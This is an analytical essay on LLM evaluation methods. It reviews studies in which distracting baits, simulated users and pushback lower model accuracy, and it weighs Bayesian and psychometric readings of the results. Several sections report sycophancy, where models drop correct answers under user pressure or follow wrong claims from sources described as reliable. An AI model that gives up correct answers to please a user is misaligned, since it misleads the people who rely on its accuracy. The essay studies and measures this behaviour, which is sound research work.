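*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a single-turn benchmark into a set of short conversations. The program can simulate earlier turns with an invented user and can add "baits", pieces of text meant to distract or mislead the model.

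The simulator gives each user one of 18 first languages, a high or low level of education, an assertive or hesitant style, and sometimes an insurance status. The user mentions language and insurance in the opening turn, and the benchmark question comes last. Kondrup and colleagues used the simulator on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and StrongReject, a set of requests that a model should refuse for safety reasons. They used the baits on both and on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the competition problems of AIME.

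| Bait | Position | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | After the question | A wrong answer that the user believes |
| Mimicry | Before the question | A false statement about the problem, such as "Note: the area is 0." |
| Are you sure? | After the question | Only those words |
| Context | Before the question | A fact on the same topic that doesn't give the answer |

The abstract mentions nine models and the methods section mentions ten, all from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families. Each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. The samples were small, with 15 AIME problems and 100 random questions each from HealthBench and StrongReject.

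All four baits produced degradation rates above 15% in every model family. On HealthBench, added context had the largest effect, with a degradation rate of 27.2%. On StrongReject, only the answer and mimicry baits exceeded 10%, and the highest rate was 12.5%. The simulated earlier turns produced degradation rates of 2.5% to 12.5% on StrongReject and up to about 17% on HealthBench. Kondrup and colleagues conclude that the models are consistently unstable.

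Averaging over five seeds makes these rates more precise, but they still include run-to-run instability. The paper reports no baseline from re-running the unaltered questions, although comparing the five original runs with one another would provide one. Noise is unlikely to explain a high rate on GSM8K, where a small model discussed in an earlier section lost only about 4% of its correct answers on a re-run.

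Noise could matter more on HealthBench, where a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria and a grade change of more than 0.3 counts as a flip. If grades for an unaltered question have a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, two runs will differ by more than 0.3 about 16% of the time.

Flip rates were higher still than degradation rates, which Kondrup and colleagues take as a sign of even greater instability. For answers scored right or wrong, the two rates are related:

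flip rate = accuracy × degradation rate + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers that become right

The flip rate exceeds the degradation rate only if wrong answers become right at a higher rate than right answers become wrong. Noise alone makes this happen for any model with an accuracy above 50%. In the earlier example of an unaltered re-run at 80% accuracy, the flip rate was 24% and the degradation rate was 15%.

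### Preserving the meaning by design

Kondrup and colleagues argue that their alterations preserve the task by design, because the original question stays verbatim. This prevents lost numbers and garbled words, but the added text can still change the task. The note that the area is 0 comes before a geometry problem about a rectangle whose area is a ratio of two positive integers. A solver who takes the note as a condition of the problem faces a contradiction. The context bait for a problem about coins, by contrast, is a true remark about when a simple coin-picking method fails, and might help a little.

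Simulated users may also change what counts as a good answer. If a user mentions having no insurance, a good medical answer might include where to find cheaper care. But the grading criteria were written for the original question, so an answer that adapts to the user could lose points. The simulator may also change the question itself. The formal definition requires the last turn to be the original question, but one style instruction begins "Make the question assertive and competitive", and another specifies simple words and short sentences.

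To check that the changes preserved the meaning, Kondrup and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini each original with its altered version and asked whether the task was the same. It judged the task to be the same for 93% of the variants on AIME, 99% on GSM8K, 100% on HealthBench and 35% on StrongReject. It also matched every variant to its original in a pool of questions, but a simple text search could do that if the variant still contains the original word for word.

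A judge like this can detect a missing condition, a changed number or a new instruction that overrides the question. If the AIME problems stayed verbatim, the judge's rejections of them must come from the added text or from its own mistakes. On StrongReject, Kondrup and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to the judge refusing to process the requests. This explanation is plausible, but most of the StrongReject variants remain unconfirmed.

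High acceptance rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge accepts variants it should reject. A judge that approved everything would also produce a 100% acceptance rate on HealthBench. Kondrup and colleagues could have measured this by including variants in which they had deliberately changed the task.

Even a perfect judge of meaning couldn't show that two versions of an item are equally difficult, because difficulty depends on how often test-takers succeed. Suppose 80% of models solve a problem on its own and 60% solve it when it follows an unhelpful fact on the same topic. The judge would be right that the task is the same, but the item may have become about one logit harder. Detecting this shift would require a DIF test. The paper reports none, and nine or ten models would be too few for a sensitive one.

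Scoring may also contribute. After "Are you sure?", a model might only confirm its answer, and a short confirmation would miss most of the content that earns points under the HealthBench criteria. Consistent with this explanation, Kondrup and colleagues found that more readable answers scored lower on HealthBench, and their readability measure gives higher scores to short answers. This explanation can't account for the effect of the context bait, because the model's last response in that test answers the full question.

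StabilityBench alone therefore doesn't rule out any of the five explanations. A smaller version, StabilityBench-Mini, gives each question one randomly chosen alteration, which saves money but makes the baits harder to compare because each is tested on different questions.

### Tasks revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users reveal their requirements gradually. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, selected it as an outstanding paper. In one problem from the study, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate one at a time in later messages.

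Laban and colleagues prepared 600 instructions for six kinds of task and ran each ten times per condition with 15 models, producing over 200,000 conversations. To test instructions given in pieces, they had GPT-4o-mini play the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Scores averaged 39% lower in these conversations than when the model received the complete instruction at once.

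Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so Laban and colleagues added a control in which the model receives all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores in this condition averaged about 95% of those for the original instruction. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces at once | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
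| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Calls to software tools | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Describing a table | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| School mathematics | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Summarising documents | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

Rewording explains little of the drop on most tasks, but it explains almost half of GPT-4o's drop on the table-description task (9.9 of 21.6 points). An average over six tasks can therefore look good even when one of them has a problem.

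The 95% is partly a result of selection, because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions for which the list scored less than 80% of the original's score in preliminary runs. This filter is still a better safeguard than a judgement of meaning, because it measures how often models succeed. But it is loose, since an instruction whose success rate fell from 95% to 76% would pass.

Noise can't explain the average drop, because the experiment compares averages over ten runs and doesn't select questions by their first result. Scoring errors are also an unlikely cause. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or the scoring software had hurt the model in about 2% of them. The scoring rules also favoured the conversations, because the model often had several attempts instead of one and the conversation ended as soon as it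 gave a correct answer.

That leaves context sensitivity, greater difficulty and a second trait. The second trait here is the ability to notice that information is missing and then wait or ask for it, since nobody can answer the opening question about Jay. In programming and mathematics, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This evidence is only suggestive, because the timing may partly reflect which problems were easier.

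Training provides better evidence because it changes the behaviour directly. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back their answers in the intermediate turns, and taught each model the final answers using only its own single-turn behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tasks given piece by piece over a conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Since the training used no correct solutions from outside, much of the original drop probably came from how the model behaves in a conversation rather than from an inability to solve the tasks.

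Splitting a task over several turns doesn't always lower scores. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, quality didn't fall. A model can translate two sentences without knowing what comes next, so it has all the information it needs in the early turns. When information was missing, two turns were enough to cause a drop, and spreading the same instruction over up to eight turns made little further difference.

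### The same information after a conversation

The list of pieces removes the conversation and also delivers all the information at once, so results from it can't show which change matters. Laban and colleagues ran another condition that helps separate the two. The conversation proceeds as usual, but at the end the user restates all the pieces in one message and the model answers again. That message contains the same information as the list, so the main difference is the conversation before it.

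The table splits the total loss into three steps, using averages over four of the tasks.

| Change | Loss for GPT-4o-mini (points) | Loss for GPT-4o (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction becomes a list of pieces | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| A conversation precedes the list | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| The user no longer restates the pieces at the end | 16.1 | 17.5 |

The middle row is the experiment's most direct evidence of context sensitivity. The last message contains everything the model needs, but the model does much worse than it does without the earlier conversation. The true loss may be larger, because the restatement also gives the model an extra attempt. As with the red-herring passage in the economics exam, one could equally say that the task became harder.

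### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues also split the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. For each instruction, they calculate both from the ten scores that a model received:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model always solves nine of ten instructions and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. Now suppose its average falls to 60 in conversations. If it always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability rises to 90.

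Across the 15 models, aptitude was 16% lower in conversations than with complete instructions, and unreliability was 112% higher. Laban and colleagues conclude that models perform worse in conversations mainly because they become less reliable.

This conclusion depends on how the measures behave when scores are either 0 or 100, as they are for four of the six tasks. The table gives each measure's expected value for ten independent attempts at one instruction, with percentiles interpolated in the usual way.

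| Chance of success on each attempt | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 12 |
| 70% | 100 | 86 |
| 50% | 99 | 98 |
| 20% | 65 | 65 |

When the chance of success falls from 95% to 50%, aptitude hardly changes and unreliability rises eightfold. In the Rasch model, making an item 2.9 logits harder lowers the chance of success by exactly this much, so a rise in unreliability is not evidence against greater difficulty. The split between aptitude and unreliability does show that models seldom lose the ability to solve a task altogether, so trying again in a new conversation may well work.

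Unreliability in these conversations comes from the simulated user, which words its messages differently each time, as well as from the model's own run-to-run instability. Laban and colleagues tried to remove both sources by setting the temperature of the model and the simulated user to zero. With complete instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversations it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, probably because one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

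### Newer models and their own earlier replies

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six tasks and found drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These are absolute differences, so they aren't comparable with the 39% and 33%. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop.

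Laban and colleagues suggested that models rely too much on their own earlier, wrong answers. To test the influence of earlier replies, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, kept every user message, replaced all of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The user's words are identical in both versions, so a difference between the last replies can't come from rewording.

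Without the models' earlier replies, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about a seventh of the average drop. Earlier replies thus seem to explain little of the overall loss, but removing them had large effects in both directions on some tasks and models. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 14.9 points.

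The small average may also understate the harm that earlier replies do. The simulated user adapts its messages to the model's questions. For example, if the model asked whether the list should be sorted, the user may have answered just "yes". Once the question is removed, the model can't tell what "yes" refers to and loses part of the task.

On tasks scored right or wrong, replacing the history turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures, but some of these changes are noise that would appear even if the model simply wrote its last reply again. Li and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-14B regenerate its last reply in 40 conversations with the history left intact. Replacing the history raised the score by 35.8 points more than regeneration alone, so noise doesn't explain the gain in those conversations. They had chosen the 40 because the model had done badly in them,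 so the size of the gain isn't typical.

The content of the earlier replies seems to matter more than their length. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short replacement.

### Questions that require a search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested how well such systems perform when a user gives a question in parts over several messages. They used 750 questions that require several facts, such as who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the conversational version, the user first asks who married someone, then adds that the husband starred in something, and finally names the series.

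The experiment consisted of 1.5 million simulated conversations, with ten language models, seven search methods, a condition without search, and five runs of each question. When the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, answer quality fell by 11.7%, or 5.1 points on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer. The drop was 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message.

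Handa and Azad used the same control as Laban and colleagues, which lets them separate the performance lost by rewording the question from the performance lost by delivering it over several turns. The table shows some of the results, with negative numbers indicating gains.

| Search method | Loss from rewording | Further loss from several turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
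| Dense (compares numerical representations of meaning) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (first extracts names from the question) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over several turns raised them by about 0.6. Without the control, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the conversation. The reworded question is harder for BM25, the keyword method, to search with because the list of pieces is full of words like "someone" and "something". The share of relevant documents that BM25 found fell from 45.6% to 18.6%.

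The apparent gain from several turns may partly reflect the fact that a conversation allows several searches and several attempts at an answer, with only the best answer counted. Handa and Azad therefore also compared 54,876 pairs of runs in which the system had found all the relevant documents both with the complete question and in the conversation. In these pairs, the conversations scored 11.6 points lower, which Handa and Azad attribute to the models' difficulty in combining evidence from different turns.

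That interpretation is plausible but not certain. According to the paper's formula, the model receives the earlier messages and replies and the documents from its latest search, but not those from earlier searches, so it may lack some of the evidence when it answers. The problem is probably modest in this comparison, since the last search alone found 51.3% of the relevant documents on average and all searches together found 55.8%. It is more serious when the system searches with only the latest message, because the last search then found 43.2% and all searches together found 61.0%. These pairs also compare the conversation with the original question, not with the list of pieces, so the 11.6 points include any effect of rewording on the language model itself.

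In conversations with search, unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Without search, unreliability stayed the same and aptitude fell by 4.0 points. Unreliability can rise even when the average score barely changes. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability nearly doubled because its best runs improved while its worst runs got worse.

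Handa and Azad also checked whether the word-overlap score was penalising correct answers in unusual wording. For three of the models, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct in substance, and the average drop was 3.8 points instead of 4.1. Penalties for unusual wording therefore explain almost none of the loss, and noise is an unlikely cause of the average drop because each question was run five times. For search methods that work directly with the question's wording, the control with all the pieces in one message supports greater difficulty as the main explanation for the loss. For HippoRAG, most of the loss appears only when the pieces arrive over several turns, so context sensitivity and the need to wait for missing information remain possible explanations.

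## Experiments on what user pushback asks of a model

If a user asks "Are you sure?" after an arithmetic answer, the arithmetic stays the same, but the model also has to decide whether to revise. That decision should depend on how likely the first answer was to be right and how much evidence the user's doubt provides, and the original question doesn't test the model's judgment of either. If the user suggests a different answer, as in one of StabilityBench's baits, the model also has to consider whether that answer is correct. Researchers need to know when a sensible reasoner would change an answer before they count a change as a failure.

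### When changing an answer is right

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(user's message if the first answer is right) / P(user's message if it is wrong)

Suppose a question has two options, a model is 80% confident in A (odds of 4 to 1), and the user favours B. If the user is right 70% of the time, independently of the model, the odds on A fall to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.71, or about 63% confidence. The model should keep A but be less sure of it. If the user is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.44, or about 31% confidence, and the model should switch to B. With two options, switching is correct whenever the user's reliability exceeds the model's confidence.

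A bare "Are you sure?" contains no alternative answer, so its value as evidence depends on how often users ask it after wrong answers and after right ones. If they ask after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a model that was 80% confident in its answer should lower its confidence to 57%. In an experiment that challenges every answer, the question carries no information and the model should stay at 80%, but it usually can't tell that it is in such an experiment.

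A model can follow Bayes' rule and still look unstable on a benchmark. Suppose it is 95% confident on half of the two-option questions and 60% confident on the other half, and its confidence matches its accuracy, so it scores 77.5% overall. It treats users as right 70% of the time, so it adopts their answers on the less certain half. If users are that reliable, its accuracy rises to 82.5%. If a researcher always names the wrong option, its accuracy falls to 47.5%, a degradation rate of 39%.

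### Advice of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared real models with this standard. They asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then told it which option another language model had chosen and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictitious, so they could set both. They estimated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, after correcting them for overconfidence.

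When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as a Bayesian update would, while supporting advice changed it 1.10 times as much. The table compares the confidence needed to resist opposing advice.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | An ideal reasoner keeps its answer above | Gemma usually kept its answer above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
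| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed advice that was right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77%. Run-to-run noise can't explain a threshold this high, because a model that is more than 50% confident in an answer should repeat it more often than not.

In an ordinary conversation, however, the model can see its first answer. When Gemma could see its own, it switched answers 39% of the time after opposing advice, compared with 85% when it could not. Its final confidence was about 9 points too high on average, rather than 30 points too low. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards an answer the model has already given, which partly cancels its overreaction to criticism. A model with both biases could have a reasonable flip rate without weighing evidence well.

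### Pressure and evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried to separate answer changes caused by pressure from those caused by evidence. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They tested four open models under four conditions:

- Baseline: the question alone.
- Pressure: "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?"
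- Evidence: a reference note that supports the correct answer.
- User evidence: the same note, presented as what the user thinks.

They applied pressure to answers that were right at first and evidence to answers that were wrong. The table shows averages over four datasets.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by evidence | Wrong answers corrected by user evidence |
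|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3 did the reverse, so it was much better at distinguishing pressure from evidence.

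The pressure message contains the user's opinion, although Ma and colleagues describe it as containing no new information. On a set of true/false claims, three of the models had an accuracy of 60% to 63% and gave up 91% to 97% of their correct answers under pressure. Switching this often could be reasonable, because a reasoner who is only 62% confident should switch if it believes users are right more than 62% of the time. The high rates are harder to justify where a model has good reason to be confident.

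They then trained the models to resist pressure, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also worsened at least one measure of useful updating. In the most extreme case, the rate at which Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers on the true/false claims fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its answers using reference notes fell by 54 points.

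The trade-off was less uniform than the count of nine suggests. In five cases a measure of updating fell by more than 10 points, but in each of the other four the largest fall was between 1 and about 5 points. One of these was a 3-point fall, which amounts to about two questions on that test. On a dataset about lesser-known people and places, Llama 3.1 became much better at resisting pressure and somewhat better at using evidence. Training for both goals at once helped, though in 7 of 16 combinations one measure still worsened while another improved.

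### Shared components

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that contribute most to yielding and to useful updating. Of the 50 most important neurons for each behaviour, 38% to 90% were the same, depending on the model and dataset. But their baseline for both behaviours had no second message, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any follow-up. A neutral follow-up would have been a better baseline.

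Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that yielding to a user is one case of a general process by which models revise answers in light of the prompt. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts, textbooks and software tools more often than they followed users, and they followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate.

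Models yielded about as often when the prompt specified that only an independent grader would see the answer and that only correctness counted. Trying to please the user in the moment therefore seems to explain little of the yielding, though training on human approval could still have created the habit.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist sources described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and 27% of reliable sources' claims, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The claims were correct for half of the questions, so Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96% of the reliable sources' wrong claims. Neither model separated correct claims from wrong ones well, although the source descriptions gave them little help.

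For stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues used only examples of users applying pressure to select 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two smaller open models, then set those weights to zero. On new questions, Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to pushback 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%, and its general abilities were mostly intact. Removing 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size had no effect.

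The change also weakened useful corrections. In Llama, a reliable source naming the correct option raised that option's log-odds by 6.1 before the change and by only 2.9 after it. The smaller response isn't necessarily worse, because with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly should raise the log-odds by about 3.3. The original model may therefore have overreacted to reliable sources too. This comparison is rough, because the model's probabilities may be overconfident and only some of the sources had a stated accuracy.

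Selecting the weights again using examples with reliable sources and no user opinions reproduced about a third of the original 1,000. Repeating the original selection with different examples of user pressure reproduced 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism, so it may be possible to train one without the other.

### Models compared with their own probabilities

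A user's opinion can change a model's answer because it is evidence or because it comes from the user. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate these effects on questions without a certain answer, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. They asked models for a probability in three conditions: with some evidence alone, with the evidence and a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. They treat the difference between the last two as sycophancy.

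For GPT-4o-mini, the third person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added 0.08, enough to move a probability from 50% to 52%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the third person's opinion lowered the log-odds slightly, and attributing it to the user added 0.62, enough to move a probability from 50% to 65%. A test without the third-person condition would have shown sizeable shifts in both models, but not how much of each shift came from attributing the opinion to the user.

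Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how probable the outcome was before considering the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They used these answers to calculate what the model should have concluded by Bayes' rule. The user's opinion increased the model's error if the model had already adjusted its estimate too far in response to the evidence, and usually reduced the error if it had adjusted too little. This is largely arithmetic, since raising an estimate moves it further from the target if it is already too high and closer if it is too low.

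The models' inconsistency without any user opinion is more revealing. GPT-4o-mini's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 with evidence alone and 0.18 with the user's opinion. The calculation also leaves the opinion out of the Bayesian answer, so any response to the opinion counts as a departure from the standard, even if the user knows something relevant. Including the opinion would require estimating the user's reliability, as in the two-option example.

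### Context sensitivity or a separate construct

These results can be read as showing that a model fails when it yields without evidence, and that the drop in accuracy is real context sensitivity. The user wants the correct answer before and after the challenge, so a model that abandons it for no good reason is unreliable. Gemma followed advice that was no more accurate than a coin toss, and the frontier models yielded even when told that only correctness mattered.

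On the other reading, the challenged item measures both arithmetic skill and deference (roughly the opposite of the steadiness in earlier examples). Deference should then have its own score, because how much to trust a user depends on who the users are, not on arithmetic.

Psychologists who test suggestibility in people already score changed answers separately from accepted suggestions. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, participants answer 20 questions, most of them misleading, about a story. The interviewer then tells them they made errors, regardless of how they did, and asks the same questions again. "Yield" counts the misleading suggestions they accept, and "Shift" counts the answers they change. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* describes the theory behind the scale, which holds that people give in only if they are uncertain,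 trust the interviewer and expect to be able to answer. The Bayesian calculation also requires uncertainty and trust.

Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, gave the test to 560 students and found a single factor behind the items for Shift, which measures changing answers under criticism. Shift correlated at only 0.35 with first-round Yield, which measures accepting misleading suggestions, but both scores were unreliable, and correcting for that raises the correlation to about 0.66. The two tendencies therefore seem to be related but distinct.

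The simplest versions of the readings predict different results for language models. If pressure also weakens some models' skill more than others', we can no longer use the first two rows of the table to tell the readings apart.

| Check | Pushback weakens the original skill equally in all models | The score also reflects deference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the original and challenged factors | Close to 1 | Clearly below 1 |
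| Losses of models matched on original skill | About equal | Unequal |
| DIF after also matching on deference, measured with other questions | Hardly changes | Shrinks |
| Effect when the user names the correct answer | No gain | Gain |

Ma and colleagues tested four models, too few for a factor analysis or a DIF test, but their results are evidence that pushback does not affect all models equally. On a set of algebra problems, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B had similar baseline accuracy (61.0% and 68.9%), a gap of about 0.35 logits. Under pressure, Llama abandoned 87.1% of its correct answers and Gemma 20.0%. Assuming their wrong answers stayed wrong, their accuracy fell to about 8% and 55%, and the gap grew to about 2.7 logits. A uniform increase in difficulty would have left the logit gap about the same.

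*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared emotional with simple pushback and found a significant difference in both models, but in opposite directions.

 *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* concludes that robustness measured on one model may not carry over to another.

Deference may be more than one trait. Gemma gave up 20.0% of its correct answers in algebra but 96.4% on the true/false claims. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the tests in the Syco-bench benchmark correlate below 0.3 with one another. Removing the weights in Shapira and colleagues' experiment also had no consistent effect on flattery or on agreement with users' moral views. A researcher who wants to match models on deference should therefore measure it with factual challenges like those in the study, but on different questions.

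The last check in the table is probably the most useful, because a model that defers should become more accurate when the user is right. In Llama 3.1 8B, a user's claim raised the log-odds of the named option by 5.9 when the user was right and the model had been wrong, and by 5.6 when the user was wrong and the model had been right. The model moved towards the user's option about as much in both cases, which fits deference much better than a general loss of skill.

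Expressing doubt without suggesting another answer had a less balanced effect. It lowered the log-odds of Llama's correct answers by 3.3 but those of its incorrect answers by only 1.6, perhaps because the model was more confident in its correct answers and its confidence in them could therefore drop more. This kind of challenge therefore supports the first reading more than a challenge that names an answer does.

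A researcher can estimate both effects by having the user name the correct answer in one condition and a wrong one in another:

log-odds of a correct final answer = skill − difficulty − cost of the challenge ± deference

Deference is added when the user is right and subtracted when the user is wrong. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are 1 without a challenge, 2 when the user names the correct answer and −1 when the user names a wrong one. The average under challenge is 0.5, so the challenge itself lowers the log-odds by 0.5. Deference is half the difference between the two challenge conditions, or 1.5. This assumes that correct and incorrect suggestions are equally persuasive, which may not hold for a model that can check them. The drop of 0.5 could still reflect either lower ability or greater difficulty, but it no longer includes the model's tendency to follow the user.
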